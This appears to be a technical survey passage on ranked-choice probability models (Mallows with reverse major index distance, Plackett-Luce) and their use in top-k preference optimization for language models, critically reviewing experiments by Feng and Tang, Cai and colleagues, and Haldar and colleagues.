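Feng and Tang, in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, solve this problem by changing the distance to the reverse major index. To calculate it, one compares each option in a ranking with the one directly below. Whenever the central ranking has the two in the opposite order, the distance increases by the number of options ranked below the upper one, so disagreements near the top add more. If the central ranking is A, B, C, D, the ranking D, B, A, C has a distance of 5, with 3 for D above B and 2 for B above A.

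With this distance, the choice probabilities have simple formulas. Suppose a set S has n options, and let [m] stand for 1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1). The option in place i of the central ranking, counting only the options in S, is the single best with probability

φ^(i−1) / [n].

A top-k ranking has probability

P(y1, …, yk | S) = φ^(d + L) / ([n] × [n − 1] × … × [n − k + 1]).

Here d is the distance accumulated along the k ranked options, counting places in S, and L is the number of unranked options that the central ranking puts above the last ranked one. (Feng and Tang write q for φ.)

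For three options with central ranking A, B, C and φ = 0.5, the sums are [3] = 1.75 and [2] = 1.5, so the denominator for a top-2 ranking is 2.625. The ranking "B, C" has d = 0, because B and C are in the central order, and L = 1, because A is unranked and belongs above C. Its probability is 0.5/2.625 = 0.190. The table gives the probabilities of all six rankings under this model, an ordinary Mallows model with the same φ, and a Plackett-Luce model with weights 4, 2 and 1.

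| Ranking | Reverse major index distance | Probability | Ordinary Mallows | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0.095 | 0.190 | 0.229 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0.190 | 0.095 | 0.057 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

All three models give A, B and C the same chances of coming first (4/7, 2/7 and 1/7). They differ only in what happens after B comes first. Under Feng and Tang's model, a person who puts B first is twice as likely to put C second as A, even though A beats C two-thirds of the time in a direct comparison. In general, the model's most likely next pick is the next remaining option down the central ranking, rather than the good option the person just passed over. This is a strange prediction for judgements of quality, and an analyst can easily check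 it against data.

The model also ignores the size of the gaps, because only order counts. With φ = 0.5, A beats both B and C two-thirds of the time, whereas the Plackett-Luce weights of 4 and 1 give A an 80% chance against C. This model cannot represent one correct answer followed by three equally wrong ones, since neighbours in the central ranking always have the same odds in a direct comparison. It also does not solve the problem of near-duplicates. With φ = 0.75, B wins 43% of comparisons with A, as in the earlier example, but adding A′ above B reduces B's share to 24%, slightly worse than under the Plackett-Luce model.

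The model needs only a central ranking and one number for dispersion. When people choose a single best option, the best-fitting central ranking is the one that least often places a rejected option above the chosen one. Top-k rankings pose the same kind of problem but with different counts. For the ranking "C, A, B" out of five options, the analyst adds 4 to the count for C over A, 3 for A over B, and 1 for B over each unranked option. Finding the best order is a hard combinatorial problem in general, but for 100 kinds of sushi, a fast approximation came within 2% of the best possible value in under five minutes, after about 21 minutes of preparation. The estimates approach the true central ranking and dispersion if people see every pair of options together often enough. Tang and Feng later adapted the model to train policies.

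Feng and Tang acknowledge that the basic model suits populations with an approximate consensus. Fitting it to the divided population gives "A, C, B" and "C, A, B" as the best central rankings, and both put everyone's second choice last. For populations without a consensus, they recommend a mixture with a separate central ranking for each group.

### Comparing models on held-out rankings

The usual measure is log loss, the average negative log-probability a model assigns to rankings it has not seen. Models must predict answers of the same form for their log losses to be comparable. For example, a log loss of 2.3 is better than random guessing (2.48) for top-2 rankings of four items, but much worse than random guessing (1.39) for single-best labels of the same four.

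The divided population shows why one score isn't enough. The table assumes a large dataset in which half the rankings are A, B, C and half are C, B, A.

| Fitted model | Where it puts B | Predicted share of first places for B | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry fit to all pairs, used as Plackett-Luce utilities | Tied with A and C | 33% | 1.79 |
| Plackett-Luce, full likelihood | Best | 41% | 1.76 |
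| Mallows with reverse major index | Worst | 17% | 1.65 |
| Mixture of two groups | Second in both groups | 0% | 0.69 |

The three models without groups disagree completely about B, and all predict that it will sometimes be ranked first, which never happens in the data. The Mallows model has the best log loss of the three, but this hardly justifies putting B last. The failure is obvious when an analyst compares the predicted and observed shares for each place, and for second choices after each first choice. The analyst can also simulate datasets from the fitted model and check whether they resemble the real data.

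The test questions should include sets whose sizes differ from those in training, because the independence assumption matters most when a model predicts choices from new sets. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, training finds the closest approximation to the true pairwise probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the data. A different selection of pairs can therefore lead to different scores, which testing only on pairs similar to the training pairs would not reveal.

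Feng and Tang followed this approach with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They turned the rankings into single-best choices, using 4,000 people's rankings for training and 1,000 for testing. They trained the models on choices from all ten kinds, or from three different sets of sushi, and tested their predictions of choices from pairs or from sets of every size. The reverse major index model generally predicted better than the Plackett-Luce model and an approximate fit of the ordinary Mallows model. The Plackett-Luce model overfitted, especially when the training data contained only choices from the full set. If one kind of sushi wins 20% of choices from all ten and another wins 1%, the Plackett-Luce model has to predict that the first wins 95% of their direct comparisons, which may be far too confident.

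This comparison did not test top-k prediction. Feng and Tang say direct comparisons are difficult to find for longer rankings, although the Plackett-Luce formula could have provided one. They found that top-1, top-2 and top-3 data all led to the same central ranking. This is reassuring about the order, but it doesn't test the model's odd prediction for second choices.

When an analyst tests a mixture model on a new person, that person's group is unknown. A fair prediction averages over the groups or uses the person's earlier answers to estimate the group. Using the ranking under test to choose the group would make the model look better than it is. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the ranking accuracy measures how well each model orders pairs within its own group, so it doesn't measure how well MoPLEx would predict a new person's ranking.

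Myers and colleagues used held-out rankings from real people to compare ways of choosing questions. In their lunar-lander study, 24 participants followed one of two instructions at random, to land softly or to stay in the air, and the algorithm did not know which. The researchers set aside ten rankings per person for testing. Choosing the most informative questions gave the same log-likelihood after 9 or 10 rankings as random questions did after 15.

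Confirming a small difference in log loss takes a lot of data. The analyst should subtract one model's loss from the other's on each ranking and calculate the standard error of the average difference. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average advantage of 0.02 takes about 900 independent rankings to reach two standard errors. Rankings from the same annotator or of the same responses are not independent, so the test set should share no annotators or prompts with the training data, and the standard error should account for those that recur within the test set. When the Plackett-Luce model performs as well as the alternative, it is usually the better choice for training a reward model, because it gives each response a score and its likelihood can be computed quickly and exactly for any k.

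## Training a policy directly on ranked answers

RLHF usually trains a reward model on annotators' rankings, then uses it to score new responses while training the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines these steps by calculating each response's utility from the policy's probabilities. Its derivation works for rankings of any length, although it is best known as a method for pairs.

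### From utilities to probabilities

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the standard RLHF objective. The policy should earn a high reward without moving far from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before preference training. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the policy writes response y to prompt x, and let π_ref(y | x) be the same probability for the reference policy. The aim is to maximise the average, over the policy's own responses, of

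v(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where v is the reward and β sets the penalty for drifting. The best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(v(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, one can use the second equation to eliminate v from the first. The quantity to average becomes β log Z(x) − β log(π/π*). The average of log(π/π*) over the policy's responses is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are the same.

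Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write, so nobody can compute it exactly for a language model. DPO avoids the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

v(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it multiplies every weight in the Plackett-Luce formula by the same factor, Z(x)^β. This factor cancels at every stage because it appears in the numerator and in every remaining term of the denominator.

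Suppose A, B, C and D are the only possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.25, and their weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. With β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The ratios π*/π_ref are then 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, which are the original weights divided by Z = 2.5. Using these ratios, A comes first with probability 1.6/4 = 0.4, and B then comes second with probability 1.2/2.4 = 0.5. The ranking "A, then B" therefore has probability 0.2, the same as with the original weights.

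A smaller β makes the policy favour the best responses more strongly. With β = 0.1, a common setting, odds of 4 to 1 for A over D require π/π_ref to be 4^10 (about a million) times as large for A as for D. Small differences per token can produce this ratio, because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens (words or pieces of words). If both responses have 200 tokens, a difference of about 7% per token is enough.

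### The top-k loss and its gradient

Let s(i) = β log(π(i | x)/π_ref(i | x)) be the score of response i. The loss for a top-k ranking y1, …, yk is

L = the sum over stages j = 1, …, k of [log(the sum of exp(s(i)) over the responses still available) − s(yj)].

This is the same loss as for a reward model, except that the scores now come from the policy. Tang and Feng derive an equivalent form. Training has five steps:

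1. Generate n responses to each prompt, preferably with the reference policy.
2. Have someone rank the best k.
3. Compute the log-probability of each response under both the policy and the reference policy.
4. Subtract, multiply by β and put the scores into the loss.
5. Update the policy, leaving the reference policy unchanged.

At the start, the two policies are identical and every score is 0. With five responses and a top-2 ranking, the loss should therefore be log 20, or about 3.00.

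The gradient is

∇L = −β × the sum over responses i of g(i) ∇log π(i | x),

where g(i) is the push on response i's score, calculated in the same way as for a reward model. For a top-2 ranking of five, the initial values of g are +0.80 for the favourite, +0.55 for the runner-up and −0.45 for each of the other three. An ordinary DPO pair gives +0.50 and −0.50.

As before, the pushes are smaller when the scores already agree with the ranking. Rafailov and colleagues found that, with pairs, the language model could degenerate without this weighting. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so it can fall even when the favourite becomes less likely, provided the other responses' scores fall further.

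Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on pairs of answers, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. It did at least as well as their reinforcement learning baselines at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in dialogue. DPO is simpler than RLHF because it generates no new text during training, but the policy therefore never gets feedback on the new responses it learns to write.

### Ranking items for users

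Top-k rankings suit a policy whose job is to rank things. In *K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025) train a language model to order films, books or products for a user. Their loss is the top-k loss above, with candidate items as the responses. They argue that users look mainly at the top of a list and that data about the order further down is unreliable.

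The useful length of a ranking can also vary. A search for one particular graphics card may have a single good result, while a search for cheap headphones may have many. Cai and colleagues therefore choose k separately for each query by counting the items that the reference model scores above a fixed threshold. They order those items by relevance label and leave the rest unranked. If the reference model scores a relevant item too low, the training data wrongly places it below the ranked ones. When the researchers deliberately swapped some of these scores, performance stayed fairly stable.

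They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that ranked 20 candidates at a time. For films (MovieLens) and books (Goodreads), the table shows how often the model put the user's actual next choice first. For product search, it shows NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant products are nearer the top.

| Training signal | Films | Books | Product search |
|---|---|---|---|
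| Pairs (DPO) | 52.6% | 49.1% | 0.753 |
| Single best | 53.7% | 48.4% | 0.748 |
| Top k, with k chosen per query | 55.8% | 50.4% | 0.763 |
| Top k, without the unranked items | 54.7% | 49.9% | 0.752 |
| Full order | 54.7% | 48.6% | 0.753 |

The top-k method came first in all three columns, but the differences are small. Every film result is a multiple of 1/95, which suggests that there were only 95 test cases. If so, the method's lead over full rankings is a single case. The book results fit a test set of 601, where the lead would be 11 cases. The product-search result is better evidence that stopping early can help, although that gain is also small.

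The fourth row of the table confirms that the unranked items are useful. Removing them from the loss lowered all three results.

Avoiding the extremes of k = 1 and k = 10 mattered more than choosing k for each query. On the film data, a fixed k of 3 put the right film first as often as the variable k did. NDCG@10 was 0.762 for the variable k, 0.757 for k = 3, 0.746 for k = 10 and 0.737 for k = 1. Training on queries with a small k before those with a larger k further raised the share of queries with the right item in first place, to 56.8% for films and 51.6% for books. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for choosing k is a heuristic.

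They also prove that top-k training can achieve higher ranking accuracy than single-best training, but the proof assumes that single-best training leaves the other items in the same relative order as in the reference model. Under the Plackett-Luce model, enough single-best labels would also reveal how the other items rank, because every item sometimes wins. The proof is therefore weaker evidence than the experiments.

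### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

Tang and Feng's ICLR 2026 paper is the most detailed study of top-k feedback for chatbots. Their framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), takes any suitable model of ranked choices, replaces its utilities with DPO scores and maximises the probability of the observed rankings. Ordinary DPO is the special case with two responses and the Bradley-Terry model.

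They tested two choice models, Plackett-Luce and their own Mallows model with reverse major index distance. Under the Mallows model, the probability of a ranking depends on a weighted count of disagreements with a central ranking. In RCPO, the policy's scores determine the central ranking. A count jumps suddenly when two scores change places, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so Tang and Feng smooth each jump with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss becomes

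L = c(x) × [the sum over i = 1, …, k − 1 of (n − i) σ(s(y_{i+1}) − s(y_i)) + the sum over unranked responses j of σ(s(j) − s(y_k))].

The factor c(x) gives more weight to prompts on which preferences seem concentrated. Tang and Feng estimate it from how predictable the model's next tokens are. For a top-2 ranking of five responses, the comparison between the top two has weight 4, and each comparison between the second-ranked response and one of the three unranked responses has weight 1.

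When the policy strongly prefers the wrong response, the Plackett-Luce gradient is large, while the smoothed Mallows gradient is close to zero. The smoothed Mallows gradient is largest when two scores are nearly equal. One mislabelled ranking therefore does less damage under the smoothed Mallows loss, but the loss also does little to correct confident mistakes.

Tang and Feng generated five responses to each of the roughly 64,000 prompts in the UltraFeedback training set. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the responses, and these scores, not human judgments, determined the rankings. The researchers trained three policies: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

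Tang and Feng used two main tests. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to one by GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled version adjusts for answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 technical prompts and compares the policy's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, and they repeated Arena-Hard with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The table gives win rates in per cent for Llama, along with training times.

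| Method | AlpacaEval | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini judge | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.4 | 24.8 | 23.6 | 20.9 | – |
| DPO, best against worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 | 1.5 |
| DPO, all pairs from the top two | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | – | 11.5 |
| Plackett-Luce, single best | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 25.1 | 3.5 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 24.9 | 3.5 |
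| Mallows, best against worst | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 | 1.5 |
| Mallows, single best | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 | 3.5 |
| Mallows, top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 | 3.5 |

The standard errors on AlpacaEval are about 1.7 points, or about 0.3 with length control. The 95% confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about 2 points either way. Both reflect the limited number of test questions, not how much the results would vary between training runs.

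Mallows top-two beat DPO by 12.8 points on AlpacaEval but by only 0.7 with length control, which suggests that much of the raw advantage came from longer answers. SimPO, a pairwise method that adjusts for length during training, had the best length-controlled result, 44.2%. Tang and Feng highlight a larger lead for Mallows top-two, 19.5 points over IPO on AlpacaEval. IPO is the strongest outside rival in their comparison because they count DPO and SimPO as special cases of their own framework.

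The results for the other two models are mixed. On Gemma, Mallows top-two beat DPO on AlpacaEval, 59.8% to 56.1%, but scored lower with length control, 55.6% to 58.0%. On Arena-Hard, it led 60.9% to 59.9%. On Mistral, it beat DPO on AlpacaEval by a wide margin, 37.6% to 19.9%, and also led with length control, but on Arena-Hard it scored 16.9%, almost the same as DPO and below SimPO's 19.3%. The paper gives no single-best results for these two models, so their results don't show what the second rank adds.

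### Whether the second rank helped

About two-thirds of the 12.8-point gain on AlpacaEval in the table came from the new loss rather than from richer feedback. Replacing the DPO loss with the Mallows loss, while keeping the same best-against-worst pairs, added 8.5 points. Comparing the favourite with all four other responses added 2.5 points, and naming the runner-up added 1.8.

With length control, the same three steps changed the win rate by −1.9, −0.1 and +2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain is the best evidence for the second rank. But under the Plackett-Luce model, the second rank lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.2 points and the ordinary one by 0.4. It raised the Arena-Hard result by only 0.2, well within the error. In a further test on 1,961 UltraFeedback prompts, Plackett-Luce gave 64.6% with single-best feedback and 64.0% with top-two, while Mallows gave 67.6% and 68.9%.

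With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the evidence for top-two rankings is weaker still. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 25.9% and Mallows top-two 25.8%, while the Mallows loss with pairs scored highest at 27.4%. On Gemma, Mallows top-two still led DPO, 51.0% to 49.4%, but the confidence intervals overlap.

This is far from the benefit that Fisher information predicts. If five responses are equally good, a single-best label carries as much information as 1.6 random pairs, and a top-2 ranking as much as 3.1, almost twice as much. But that calculation assumes noisy choices, and Skywork's scores put the same five responses in the same order every time, so an extra rank has no noise to average out. The second rank also mainly improves estimates for the weaker responses, which may matter less when the policy's main task is to write good ones.

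Another possible reason appears in the gradients. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes five responses up or down at the start of training, scaled so that the push on the favourite is 1.

| Loss | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Plackett-Luce, single best | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 1 | 0.69 | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
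| Mallows, single best | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Mallows, top two | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Under the Mallows loss, the second rank makes no difference at first. The runner-up loses to the favourite with weight 4 and beats three other responses with weight 1 each, so it starts with the same small downward push as the unranked responses. It begins to rise only once the favourite's score is about 1.1 higher, assuming the other scores are still equal. The same cancellation happens for any k. Since this is the loss that benefited from a second rank, the lack of an initial effect is a reason to be cautious about the 1.8-point gain.

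The DPO baseline also used information from more than two responses. Its pair was the best and worst of the same five, so Skywork had to score all five to find it. An annotator would need up to six comparisons to find the best and worst of five, the same maximum as for finding the top two in order. The experiment therefore compares ways of using an existing ranking, and provides little evidence on whether to ask annotators for pairs or rankings.

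### Splitting rankings into pairs

A top-2 ranking of five responses implies seven pairs. Training with DPO on all seven took almost eight times as long as training on only the best and worst response, and it lowered the win rate on the UltraFeedback test prompts from 62.4% to 52.0%.

That is a much bigger loss than rank-breaking alone should cause. Tang and Feng explain that splitting rankings greatly enlarges the dataset, which suggests that they treated the pairs as separate training examples. If so, the policy saw the favourite four times in one pass through the data and made about seven times as many updates. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted under similar conditions. Keeping each ranking's pairs together, as InstructGPT's engineers did, would also avoid most of the extra training time.

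### Varying k and n

Tang and Feng also trained Llama with the Mallows loss on longer rankings of the same five responses. A top-4 ranking of five is a full ranking.

| Places ranked | AlpacaEval | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 52.6 | 41.1 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 51.1 | 39.9 | 37.4 |

Ranking two responses worked best on AlpacaEval, and ranking three worked best on Arena-Hard. Apart from the length-controlled results, the differences are within the reported errors. Tang and Feng suggest that lower places are harder to distinguish and so add noise. That may be true of people, who can tire as they rank, but in this experiment every place came from one set of reward-model scores. If the lower places are unreliable here, nearly equal scores are a more likely cause.

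With three responses, ranking the top two instead of labeling only the best did not help on AlpacaEval. The Mallows win rate fell from 50.5% to 49.7%, and from 40.3% to 39.6% with length control, while the Arena-Hard result rose from 36.3% to 36.9%. A top-2 ranking of three responses is complete, so it adds the order of the other two, which is the only information a single-best label leaves out.

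Including more responses in the loss raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate slightly. Under the Mallows model with only the favourite identified, the win rate was 48.7% with two responses, 50.5% with three and 51.2% with five. Arena-Hard stayed between 36.3% and 36.5%, and the length-controlled results showed no trend. Training time depends mainly on the number of responses, n, because the policy has to process each one. Ranking more of the same responses adds almost no training time.

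The researchers also report that Mallows top-two matched DPO's full-data performance after using roughly 40% of the data. However, it trained on five responses per prompt, while DPO trained on two. Five responses for 40% of the prompts is about as many in total as two responses for all of them, so the method saves prompts rather than training computation.

### Ranked f-divergence optimization

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, use a ranking to define two distributions, one mostly of highly ranked responses and one mostly of lower-ranked ones. They propose a loss that trains the policy to tell the two apart and is not derived from a model of choice. Each choice of f-divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, gives a different loss.

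For full rankings of five responses, the researchers give the places from first to fifth weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0 in the upper distribution. Their weights in the lower distribution are 0, 0.04, 0.13, 0.29 and 0.54. With a measure called total variation, the loss is then

L = −½ × the sum over places i of (upper weight − lower weight) × σ(s(i)).

The differences are +0.40, +0.26, +0.07, −0.19 and −0.54, so training initially raises the top three responses and lowers the bottom two, with the strongest push on the worst. Unlike the Plackett-Luce loss, which compares scores, this loss uses each score separately, so adding a constant to every score would change its value.

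Haldar and colleagues prove that, if the policy can represent the ideal scores exactly, a better response never scores lower than a worse one, though the two may tie. With total variation, the ideal score depends only on whether a response is more typical of the upper distribution or the lower one, so the theorem does not guarantee that the policy learns the full order.

The researchers generated five responses to each of 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts, one from each of five model configurations, and the Skywork reward model ranked them. They discarded any prompt where two neighbouring responses in the ranking scored less than 0.5 apart, leaving 1,675 prompts for training and 369 for testing. Before this filtering, 11.5% of the complete rankings contained an exact tie, which confirms that a reward model's ordering of nearby responses can be arbitrary.

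One of their comparisons is better controlled than Tang and Feng's test of splitting rankings into pairs. They trained policies with DPO on the pairs from each full ranking and with the Plackett-Luce loss on the ranking itself, using the same number of updates for both. The table gives the rank correlation between each policy's ordering of the test responses and Skywork's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The policies are Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The last two rows show the f-divergence method with two measures of difference, total variation and reverse KL.

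| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| Total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| Reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

Rankings did slightly better than pairs at every model size, although the difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter model was about as large as the standard error. When the number of updates was held constant, splitting rankings into pairs no longer caused the collapse that Tang and Feng observed. As in their study, changing the loss made a bigger difference than keeping the rankings whole.

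Improving the overall ranking did not always make the model better at picking the best response. Without preference training, the 7-billion-parameter model picked the best response 29.3% of the time. The Plackett-Luce loss raised this to 30.5%, while total variation lowered it to 28.4%. The rank correlations may also be easier to improve than they look, because the smallest of the five generating models produced the worst response to about 80% of prompts before filtering. A policy could therefore improve its correlation partly by recognising that model's style.

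Haldar and colleagues also compared written answers on AlpacaEval, this time against each policy's untrained version. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, total variation won 81% of comparisons and the Plackett-Luce loss won 57%. The figures were 95% and 69% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, 66% and 51% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and 55% and 49% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, where Plackett-Luce did slightly worse than no training. The Mallows loss beat Plackett-Luce on all four models, which supports Tang and Feng's finding about the two losses. These win rates do not control for answer length, which made a large difference in Tang and Feng's results.

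In one experiment, training on more ranked responses improved both rank correlation and first-choice accuracy. The response sets grew along with the rankings, so the result reflects the combined effect of larger sets and more ranks.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

To isolate the value of an extra rank, an experiment should keep the prompts, responses and choice model the same and change only k. Tang and Feng's comparison of single-best and top-two training comes close to this, but it needs repeated runs with different random seeds. Each version should have the same number of updates, but its β and learning rate should be tuned separately because adding a rank changes the size of the gradient.

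The test also has to be large enough. With 805 AlpacaEval questions, the standard error of the difference between two independent win rates is about 2.4 points, which is larger than the gain from a second rank. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 4,500 questions. Comparing the two policies' answers question by question could reduce that number. Using several judges and controlling for length would help show whether the answers had really improved.

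A team deciding what to ask its annotators needs a different experiment, one in which people rank the responses and each type of feedback gets the same amount of annotator time. In the time it takes to rank the top two of five responses, an annotator might judge two or three separate pairs from different prompts. Those pairs should be ones an annotator could receive in practice, such as random pairs, rather than the best and worst of five responses that someone has already sorted. Training on each type of feedback should also use the same amount of computation.

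All the models in these experiments are small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and Tang and Feng's three date from 2023 and 2024. Tang and Feng generated the responses with the same models they were training. A stronger policy might produce five good answers, and the lower ranks would then reflect finer differences in quality. It might also produce five nearly identical answers, whose ranks would mean very little.
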